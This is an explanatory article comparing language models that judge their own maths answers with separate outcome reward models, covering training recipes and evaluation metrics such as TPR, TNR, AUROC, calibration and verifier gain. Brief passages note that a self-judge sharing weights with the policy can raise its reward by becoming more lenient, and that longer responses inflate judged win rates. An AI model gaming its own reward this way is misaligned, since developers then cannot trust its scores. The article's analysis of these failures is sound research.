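# How accurately language models judge their own answers, compared with separate outcome reward models

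## What it means for a model to judge its own answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. A model that can write a solution to a maths problem can also judge the solution by writing "Yes" or "No", because these are tokens too. Alternatively, developers can train a second model only to score answers. Both kinds of verdict are useful because language models' wrong answers read as fluently as their correct ones, and there is usually no answer key outside benchmarks and training sets.

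*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model judging its own answer. Three positive integers a, b and x form an "O'Hara triple" if √a + √b = x, and the problem asks for x when a is 36 and b is 25. The model rewrites √36 as √(9 × 4) = 3√4 but evaluates this as 12 instead of 6, so it answers 17 instead of 11. It is then asked a fixed question, whether its most recent final answer is correct, and it answers "No". On its second attempt it gets 6 + 5 = 11. Alternatively, a separate outcome reward model could be given the problem and the faulty solution and return a score between 0 and 1.

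The model that wrote the 17 is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here tokens. When the policy also judges the answer, it is a *self-judge*. The separate model is an *outcome reward model* (ORM), trained on examples labeled right or wrong to score whether a whole answer is correct. It is an *external ORM* if its weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network does, are separate from the policy's.

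### Building an outcome reward model

The standard recipe comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with known answers, and trained a GPT-3 model on the training portion using *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of a written solution more probable given the problem. They then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem from the fine-tuned model and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Finally, they trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution. If the O'Hara problem had been in the training set, they would have labelled every sample ending in 11 correct and every sample ending in 17 incorrect, regardless of the steps leading to the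 answer.

The second model is itself a language model, with a small addition that outputs one number z for a problem x and a solution y. A sigmoid function squeezes z into a score r(x, y) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write the usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)}\big[\log r(x, y^+)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^-)}\big[\log\big(1 - r(x, y^-)\big)\big]$$

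where y⁺ is a correct solution, y⁻ is an incorrect one, and each 𝔼 is an average over examples of that sort. Take the solution that ends in 17. A score of 0.9 contributes −ln(0.1), about 2.3, to the loss, while a score of 0.1 contributes only about 0.1, so training pushes the score down. Cobbe and colleagues actually used squared error by default and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

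"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one its verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain the paper equates with making the model about 30 times larger.

Labelling solutions by their final answer requires only an answer key, but it marks a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the ORM with a process-supervised reward model, which learns from labels on each step. To get the step labels, the team paid people to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Yet the ORM's predictions agreed more closely with these human step labels than with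 the outcome labels it had trained on, though the team warned that this might be peculiar to that dataset. Newer training sets still label by final answer but then filter the results. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the data behind AceMath-RM, a reward model for maths, start from automatic comparison with reference answers, and a ranking and filtering stage then removes some of the solutions that were right by luck.

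Cobbe's team kept the network that writes solutions separate from the one that judges them, to prevent the first from overfitting, but said that combining them should be possible in principle.

### Getting a verdict from the policy itself

The most direct method is to read off a probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models propose an answer, showed each model its own proposal with the options True and False, and recorded the probability it put on True. With "Yes" as the token, the score is

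$$s(x, y) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

where I is the prompt that asks whether the answer is correct. This needs no extra training at all. When their largest model, of 52 billion parameters, gave one of its answers a score above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without example judgements in the prompt, though, the scores tended to sit near 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that models have more trouble judging their own samples than answers from other sources. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie near its boundary between plausible and implausible, or that the model may be overconfident about them. As support, they report that models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This fits their explanation, but small models also make cruder mistakes, which any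 judge would spot more easily.

A model can also write out a check before giving its verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained models to check a solution step by step before answering "Yes" or "No", then averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks per solution. One of their test problems includes two streaming services that cost $10 *each*, with 20% off for bundling. The solution being judged counts $10 for both services together, so it charges $8 for the bundle instead of $16. An ordinary ORM gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the verifier that reasoned first recalculated the bundle and gave it 0.0015. This is a single chosen example, and the verifier was a separate model rather than a self-judge, but it shows that a written check can catch an error that an ORM misses.

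Xiong and colleagues let their model reason before its verdict in some experiments and asked for a bare "Yes" or "No" in others. In both, they sampled the verdict token instead of reading its probability, which lets the method run on standard software but makes the judgement coarser. With ordinary sampling, a model that assigns 60% probability to "Yes" will output "No" 40% of the time, and a single sampled word provides no score for setting a threshold.

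A model can also be prompted to score an answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to justify its score briefly and award a response up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None of these criteria is explicitly correctness, so a clear derivation of a wrong answer could still earn several points. The prompt's wording matters a great deal. Before any training as a judge, the model ranked pairs of responses the same way human raters did 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but 26.6% of the time with another five-point prompt that presented the levels as multiple choice.

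The last form doesn't involve asking the model a question, but it requires some background on reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more probable. For maths and code, the reward can come from checking the answer against a known result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this as the newest of the three main methods for training a model after its initial training on raw text. Open-ended requests have no known result to check against, so developers train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of responses and use its scores as the reward.

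Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The usual objective is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

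Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So any model that has gone through this kind of preference tuning carries an *implicit reward*: how much more probable the answer has become since the reference model. With β at 0.1, an answer that is now four times as probable scores about 0.14 and one that is half as probable scores about −0.07, apart from the Z(x) term. That term is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the question, and it cancels when one compares two answers to the same question. The implicit reward can therefore rank 11 above 17. It cannot tell anyone whether either of them is right. (It also differs from the raw log-probability of an answer, which *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses as a self-reward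 in a theoretical analysis. That quantity favours whatever the model already finds likely.)

These methods can disagree even when they run on the same weights. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompted judge with the implicit reward inside a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model over three rounds of training. The two methods disagreed about which response was better in 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. A claim about "the model's own judgement" therefore means little unless it specifies which method produced the judgement.

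### What the verdicts are for

One use of a judge is to choose among samples. The policy writes several answers, and the judge either picks the best, as in Cobbe's experiments, or gives scores that weight a vote. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each sample counts as 1 + α·s votes for its final answer, where s is the model's probability of "Yes" and α sets how much the scores count. Suppose three samples give 17 with scores of 0.1 each, and two give 11 with scores of 0.9 each. A plain majority vote picks 17. With α at 1, 11 wins because it gets 3.8 votes and 17 gets 3.3.

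A model's verdict can also decide whether it revises an answer. In the loop that Xiong and colleagues built, the model tries again until it accepts its own answer. A mistaken "Yes" therefore makes the wrong answer of 17 final, while a mistaken "No" makes the model redo a correct 11. Because the loop stops as soon as the model accepts, their Llama-3-8B model averaged 1.65 attempts per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1.25 on GSM8K. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the judge also writes feedback, which the policy reads before it tries again.

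The most ambitious use of a model's scores for its own answers is as a reward in training, as in the original self-rewarding proposal. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each of several thousand new prompts and scored every response three times with the five-point prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a preference pair, and direct preference optimisation on those pairs produced the next model. Over two rounds of this process, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%.

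Those gains need some discounting because average response length more than doubled over the same period, and the team acknowledged that longer responses tend to get better marks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% across the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at maths, and has the model judge individual steps to address this. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a further risk specific to this use. When the judge and policy share weights, the reward can rise simply because the judge has become more lenient.

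### Why use a self-judge, and what could go wrong

The practical argument for having a model judge its own answers is that only one model has to run. An external ORM is usually a language model too, and Cobbe's team made theirs as large as the policy by default, which roughly doubles the weights a system has to keep in memory.

The other argument is that a self-judge can improve as the policy does. Developers usually train a reward model once and then freeze it, so it can't improve. Yuan and colleagues hoped their self-judge would, and to a degree it did. Its agreement with human rankings of response pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7% over two rounds, with no new examples of judging. Most of the improvement had come earlier, when supervised judging examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. These figures also measure agreement with human taste in chat responses, not the ability to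 tell right answers from wrong ones.

A frozen judge is also vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the answers or questions a judge trained on and those it must judge. An ORM learns from answers that a particular policy wrote, and if the policy then trains further, its answers become unlike the ones the ORM learned from. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty on drifting from the reference model, since the reward model is accurate only near its training data. The natural remedy is to train the judge on *on-policy data*, meaning answers written by the current version of the policy. A self-judge is well placed to do this, because a policy in reinforcement learning continually produces new answers. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model trained in this way. When the model's progress stalls, training switches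 for a while to having it judge its own current answers, and the developers report that this speeds up convergence.

Sharing weights between the policy and the judge does not by itself prevent the shift. If the judging examples come from an earlier version of the policy, a self-judge is out of date in the same way as an external ORM. Judges that write out their reasoning also face the shift in another form. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* points out that a judge trained to imitate another judge's written checks must, in use, continue from its own text, which can stray from the examples it learned from.

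The remaining worry is *capacity*, or how much a model of a given size can learn, since one set of weights has to serve two tasks. Developers have several ways to train both. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), for instance, trains a model first to judge and then to answer, or alternates between the two. The tasks may not have to compete. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier scored solutions better when its training also included ordinary text prediction on them. But Xiong and colleagues reported that their self-judge was less accurate overall than an external ORM, and they suspected both distribution shift and limited capacity.

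## Measuring how accurate a judge is

To test a judge, researchers have the current policy answer problems with known solutions. They mark each answer against the answer key, then ask the judge for a verdict on each one without showing it the key. The answers should come from the current policy because a judge may do better on another model's mistakes, as Kadavath and colleagues found.

Every verdict then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that it rejects. A true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that it rejects, and a false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it accepts. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

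$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers and 80 are correct. The judge accepts 76 of those 80 and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so its TPR is 95% and its TNR is 50%.

Plain accuracy blends the two rates in proportions that depend on the policy. If b is the *base rate*, the share of the judged answers that are in fact correct, then

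$$\text{accuracy} = b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{TNR}$$

which comes to 86% in the example. If the same judge, with the same two rates, moves to a weaker policy that is right only half the time, its accuracy drops to 72.5%. F1, another common summary, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 91.6% in the example. It leaves out true negatives altogether, so it gives no direct credit for catching a wrong answer.

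*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the plain average of TPR and TNR. In the example, this average is 72.5% at any base rate, and a judge that always answers "Yes" gets 50%. The paper's argument is about using a judge to compare models. If a policy's true accuracy is x, the judge accepts a share TPR·x + (1 − TNR)(1 − x) of its answers, so the true difference between two policies is multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J. With a J of 0.45, a 10-point difference in accuracy looks like 4.5 points.

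The judge with the higher balanced accuracy can still be the wrong choice for other purposes. In one of Collot's examples, two judges check 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. But 41% of the responses B flags are real violations, compared with 32% for A, so B would be better for someone who only acts on flagged cases. It therefore helps to report TPR and TNR separately before combining them.

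### What 87.2% accuracy can hide

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both to solve maths problems and to judge its own solutions. When the model judged its own answers to MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it scored 87.2% accuracy and 92.8 F1. It answers 83.6% of MATH500 correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would score about 83.6% accuracy and 91.1 F1. The trained model beats that baseline by about 3.6 points in accuracy and 1.7 in F1.

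The paper reports neither TPR nor TNR, but accuracy and F1 together pin down two of the four counts. With 500 verdicts, the self-judge's row fits only 414 correct answers accepted and 22 wrong answers rejected. If 418 answers were correct, which is 83.6% of 500, then 82 were wrong and the self-judge let 60 of them through. The same calculation works for four of the other judges that Zhang's team gave these answers to:

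| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Implied TPR | Implied TNR | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 83.6% | 91.1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Self-judge (7B) | 87.2% | 92.8 | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0% | 78.2 | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 91.6 | 96% | 29% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 89.0% | 93.7 | 98% | 41% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.5 | 100% | 40% | 70% |

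The Llama model's accuracy is 20 points lower than the self-judge's, even though it catches nearly half of the wrong answers and the self-judge catches about a quarter. Its accuracy is lower because it also rejects 29% of the correct answers, and there are five times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

These implied rates assume that 418 of the answers were correct. The 83.6% score behind that number comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and it is unclear from the paper whether the judged answers are those same ones. Claude's row implies that Claude accepted 418 correct answers, so at least that many were correct. Llama's row implies that Llama rejected 39 wrong answers, so at most 461 were correct. If 461 were correct, the self-judge's TNR would be 56%, but the policy would have been right 92% of the time, far above its reported 83.6%.

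The row for the untrained base model also lists two figures, 73.2% accuracy and 84.93 F1, that cannot both come from the same verdicts. For a given accuracy A, F1 is highest when there are no true negatives, and then equals 2A/(1 + A), so an accuracy of 73.2% allows an F1 of at most 84.5. One plausible explanation is that some outputs contained neither a "Yes" nor a "No", and that these counted as errors for accuracy but were left out of F1. The paper does not explain how it treated such outputs. If they were common in the other rows too, the implied rates above would change.

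Researchers often discard unreadable verdicts. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, for example, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) discard outputs that lack a boxed final answer. But the missing verdicts may not be a random sample. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found unreadable output in 18.8% of the trials where the model's answer was correct and 10.1% of those where it was wrong. It is safer to report how many verdicts were unreadable and to count each one the way the finished system would treat it, which will often be as a rejection.

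When a policy gets most problems wrong, the baseline is a judge that always answers "No". On problems from AIME 2024, a harder competition, Zhang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy is right 43.0% of the time, so that judge would be about 57.0% accurate. The policy's self-judge was 56.67% accurate, which is about the same.

### How many wrong answers a test needs

A TNR of 22 out of 82 is a rough estimate. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion, which relies on a normal approximation, fails when samples are small or the proportion is near 0 or 1. A judge that rejects all of 20 wrong answers would get an interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settled on Wilson for right-or-wrong data after testing the alternatives on synthetic and real evaluations.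 With n cases, an observed proportion p̂ and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{n\hat p + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}$$

This gives a range of 84% to 100% for the judge with 20 out of 20, and 18% to 37% for the 7B self-judge's implied 22 out of 82.

For TNR, n is the number of wrong answers, and a strong policy produces few of them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates how many cases are needed using Agresti-Coull intervals, which are similar to Wilson intervals. For a true rate of 80%, an interval of ±10 points takes 61 cases, ±5 takes 245, and ±2.5 takes 983. To get the 245 wrong answers needed for ±5 points, a policy that is right 83.6% of the time has to write about 1,500 answers, and one that is right 95% of the time has to write 4,900.

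Sampling several answers to each problem is an easy way to collect more wrong answers, but it makes the estimate of the judge's accuracy less precise than their number suggests, because wrong answers to one problem often share a mistake that the judge either catches or misses every time. Anglin's correction, designed for several texts by one person, divides the number of cases by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases per group and ρ measures how alike they are. If 245 wrong answers come from 49 problems, five each, and ρ is 0.5, they give about as much precision as 82 independent ones. Asking the judge about the same answer again helps even less, since repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent either, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out.

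### Ranking and calibration

An ORM produces a score between 0 and 1, and so does a self-judge if developers use its probability of "Yes" as the score. TPR and TNR then depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. With a higher threshold, the judge rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) writes it as

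$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[\,p^+ > p^-\,] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[\,p^+ = p^-\,]$$

where p⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen correct answer and p⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer wins in three of the four possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5. When a judge only outputs "Yes" or "No", most pairs may be ties, and the formula reduces to balanced accuracy. So comparing the AUROC of an ORM's scores with that of a self-judge's sampled words partly measures how coarse the words are.

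An AUROC above 0.5 can also depend on very few answers. In "Verbal Confidence Saturation", models nearly always stated the maximum numerical confidence. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68 because of the 3% to 13% of responses with lower stated confidence.

*Calibration* concerns whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A judge is calibrated if answers that it scores at 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts n answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share correct:

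$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_k - \text{mean score}_k\,\big|$$

If a judge gives 60 answers a score of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are correct, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.1. If it gives another 40 answers a score of 0.3 and 12 of them (30%) are correct, the gap is 0. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

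A judge can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all of a calibrated judge's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes the scores too low. If 80% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when the order is informative. Calibration matters when someone acts on the score itself, for instance by sending every answer below 0.5 to a person.

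### Verifier gain

None of these measures tells a developer how much better the policy's answers get once a judge filters them. Lu and colleagues, in a study of 37 models, proposed *verifier gain* for this. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, called precision, minus the policy's accuracy without a judge:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} - b$$

In the 100-answer example, 76 of the 86 accepted answers are correct, so precision is 88.4% and the gain is 8.4 points. The gain depends on the policy as well as the judge. With the weaker policy that is right half the time, the same judge's gain is 15.5 points, because there are more wrong answers to remove.

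The measure comes from *rejection sampling*, in which the policy keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues compared the gains predicted by the measure with the gains from actual resampling for all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones more closely at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

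On the MATH500 verdicts from Zhang's team, again assuming 418 correct answers, the 7B self-judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both have a gain of 3.7 points, although Llama is 20 points less accurate as a judge. Llama accepts only 68% of answers, while the self-judge accepts 95%, but the answers they accept are equally likely to be correct.

With a limited number of samples, TPR matters too. "Sample, Mix, or Verify?" considers a system that draws N answers to a problem and submits a random one of those that the judge accepts. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted is a = TPR·p, and the chance that the judge accepts it at all is s = a + (1 − TNR)(1 − p). The system then succeeds with probability

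$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big)$$

If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time and the judge's TPR and TNR are both 90%, one sample succeeds 18% of the time. This is slightly below the 20% without a judge, because the judge sometimes rejects the only correct answer. Four samples succeed 48% of the time and sixteen succeed 69% of the time. More samples hardly help after that, because the success rate cannot exceed a/s, which is 69.2% here. With the same policy, only a judge with a higher ratio of TPR to 1 − TNR (the share of wrong answers it accepts) would raise that ceiling.

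### Good over all problems, poor on each one

That formula applies to one problem at a time. TPR, TNR, AUROC and verifier gain are usually calculated from the pooled answers to many problems, which can make a judge look much more useful than it is.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example in which a policy answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A judge scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. The judge's AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers, but within each question it is 0.5, no better than chance.

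Verifier gain has the same flaw. That judge accepts ten answers, nine of them correct, so its precision is 90%, which is a gain of 40 points over the policy's accuracy of 50%. But resampling would leave accuracy at 50%, because the judge accepts the first answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one. The system can reach 90% accuracy only if it may decline to answer and is scored only on the questions it does answer.

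Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities with an identity:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. In the two-question example, λ is 0.18. In a test with one answer per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled figure contains no comparisons between answers to the same problem. A score that reflects only the problem's difficulty can do very well on such a test. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut's difficulty estimate reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal signals after its first four tokens. The reconstruction scored 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems.

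Those signals come from the very start of an attempt, so a judge that reads the finished solution should have more information. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) collected four models' reported confidence on nine benchmarks and compared only attempts at questions of equal difficulty. The average AUROC was still 0.74. Difficulty can't explain this result, although the comparison is still between attempts at different questions.

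How much this matters for choosing an answer is the subject of a March 2026 study by Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. It took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. The responses came from Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored every response separately from 0 to 100, and the response with the highest score won, with ties broken at random. Landesberg compared the picks with reference quality scores that came with the data, using a measure called recovery:

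$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider adequate. But recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

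About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and 81% in the reference scores, was between prompts. The two sets of scores tended to be high for the same prompts, but that doesn't help anyone choose among four responses to one prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time.

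Easy comparisons can inflate the result further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four responses apart.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly helped in a large test but did worse than separate scores in a smaller one. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the smaller test, the judge compared every possible pair of four candidates. Recovery was 12.3% against 26.2% for separate scores with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and 68.6% against 79.8% with GPT-5, and direct comparison used more than twice as many tokens in both cases. This test covered only 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini and 40 with GPT-5, so it mainly shows that the first result may not carry over.

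These judges were external, and the analysis measured chat quality rather than correctness. Landesberg repeated it on 512 maths problems, each with 32 answers labelled right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within problems. This gap was smaller because most of the variation in correctness was now between answers to the same problem. Recovery was still just 30%. Testing a judge that will choose among samples therefore requires several answers per problem and an AUROC calculated within each problem that has both correct and wrong answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposed a closely related measure, the fraction of same-question pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence.

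### Making two judges comparable

A fair comparison between a self-judge and an external ORM has both score the same answers. If each judge scores a different policy's output, a difference in accuracy may come from the share of answers that are correct or from how obvious the mistakes are. Using the same answers also makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard batch affects both judges.

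A fair comparison between judges also requires the same correctness labels and the same treatment of unreadable verdicts. Automatic checkers can disagree about whether 0.5 matches an answer key of 1/2, and if a checker marks a correct answer wrong, any judge that accepts the answer gets a lower true negative rate (TNR).

The rule for choosing the threshold should be fixed in advance. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximises Youden's J on labelled data separate from the test set. A self-judge that outputs only "Yes" or "No" has no threshold to adjust, but the ORM does. Suppose the self-judge has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 50%, and the ORM has a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 70%. Neither is clearly better. To compare them at the same TPR, we can lower the ORM's threshold until it also accepts 95% of correct answers. If its TNR is still above 50%, the ORM is better at that operating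 point.

The last requirement is that both judges use the same amount of computation. An ORM usually reads a solution once and returns a number, while a self-judge may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, or give several verdicts that are then averaged. That extra computation could instead be used to generate more samples from the policy. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared judges that return a score and judges that reason, using equal computation, and found scoring more practical and efficient under realistic budgets.

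## Comparing a self-judge with an external reward model

In early 2025, Xiong and colleagues compared their self-judge with an external ORM trained on the same labelled solutions. The self-judge scored answers from its own policy, while the ORM scored answers from an earlier version of that policy. The main gap they reported therefore reflects the difference between policies as well as the difference between judges. An additional measurement in the paper partly separates the two effects.

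### Building the two judges

The model first writes 50 solutions to each training problem, and an automatic checker compares the final answers with the key. The model then judges each solution eight times, and Xiong and colleagues keep one verdict that agrees with the checker. Next, they tell the model that its solution is wrong, whether or not it is, and collect eight revisions of each wrong solution and four of each correct one.

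The filtering keeps three kinds of conversation. In the first, a wrong solution gets a "wrong" verdict and then a correct revision. In the second, a correct solution gets a "correct" verdict and the conversation stops. In the third, which the paper calls correct-to-correct, a correct solution gets a mistaken "wrong" verdict and then a revision that is still correct. Training on the third kind uses only the revision, so the model learns to keep a correct answer after a mistaken verdict without learning to give mistaken verdicts.

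Fine-tuning on verdicts and revisions made the model's first attempts slightly worse, so the team also trained it on the correct first solutions. The fine-tuned model therefore solves problems a little differently from the model that produced its training data.

The filter keeps a wrong solution only if at least one of its revisions is correct, so the data excludes mistakes that the model can't fix. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. These mistakes may also be the hardest for the model to recognise. The ORM learned from the same dataset, so the exclusion shouldn't favour either judge, but it could lower the true negative rate (TNR) of both.

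The team used this recipe in two settings. In the first, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics, reasoned before each verdict and learned from 32,000 conversations. In the second, two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 answered only "Yes" or "No", and the training verdicts came directly from the checker. Llama-3-8B-it solved 20.7% of the MATH test problems on its first attempt, while Llama-3-SFT, which had extra training on worked maths solutions, solved 36.2%.

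The detailed comparison with an external ORM uses Llama-3-SFT. Call it the original policy, and call the version that has learned to judge itself the new policy. These are the results on MATH:

| Judge | Policy that wrote the answers | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ORM | Original | 66.9% | 88.4% |
| Self-judge | Original | 67.0% | 86.7% |
| Self-judge | New | 70.0% | 76.4% |

The middle row isn't strictly self-judging, since the new model grades its predecessor's answers. This extra measurement makes a decomposition possible.

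The new policy solves 37.1% of the problems on its first attempt, so the base rates are nearly equal and overall accuracy is a fair summary here. It is 80.6% for the ORM, 79.6% for the self-judge on the original policy and 74.0% for the self-judge on its own answers. Verifier gain falls further, from 40.4 points to 37.9 and then 26.5. (The self-judging system still ended with slightly more correct final answers, 40.3% against 39.2%, but 0.9 points of that lead were already there at the first attempt.)

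### Splitting the gap

The ORM rejects 88.4% of wrong answers and the self-judge rejects 76.4% of its own, a difference of 12.0 points. Going down the table one row at a time splits it:

$$\underbrace{88.4 - 76.4}_{12.0} \;=\; \underbrace{(88.4 - 86.7)}_{\text{change of judge: } 1.7} \;+\; \underbrace{(86.7 - 76.4)}_{\text{change of policy: } 10.3}$$

Xiong and colleagues attribute 1.7 points of the loss to limited capacity. Both judges scored the same policy and learned from the same data, but the self-judge's weights also had to solve problems and revise solutions. They attribute the rest, about 86% of the loss, to distribution shift. The self-judge learned from the original policy's answers, but fine-tuning changed the policy, so it had to judge answers unlike those in its training data.

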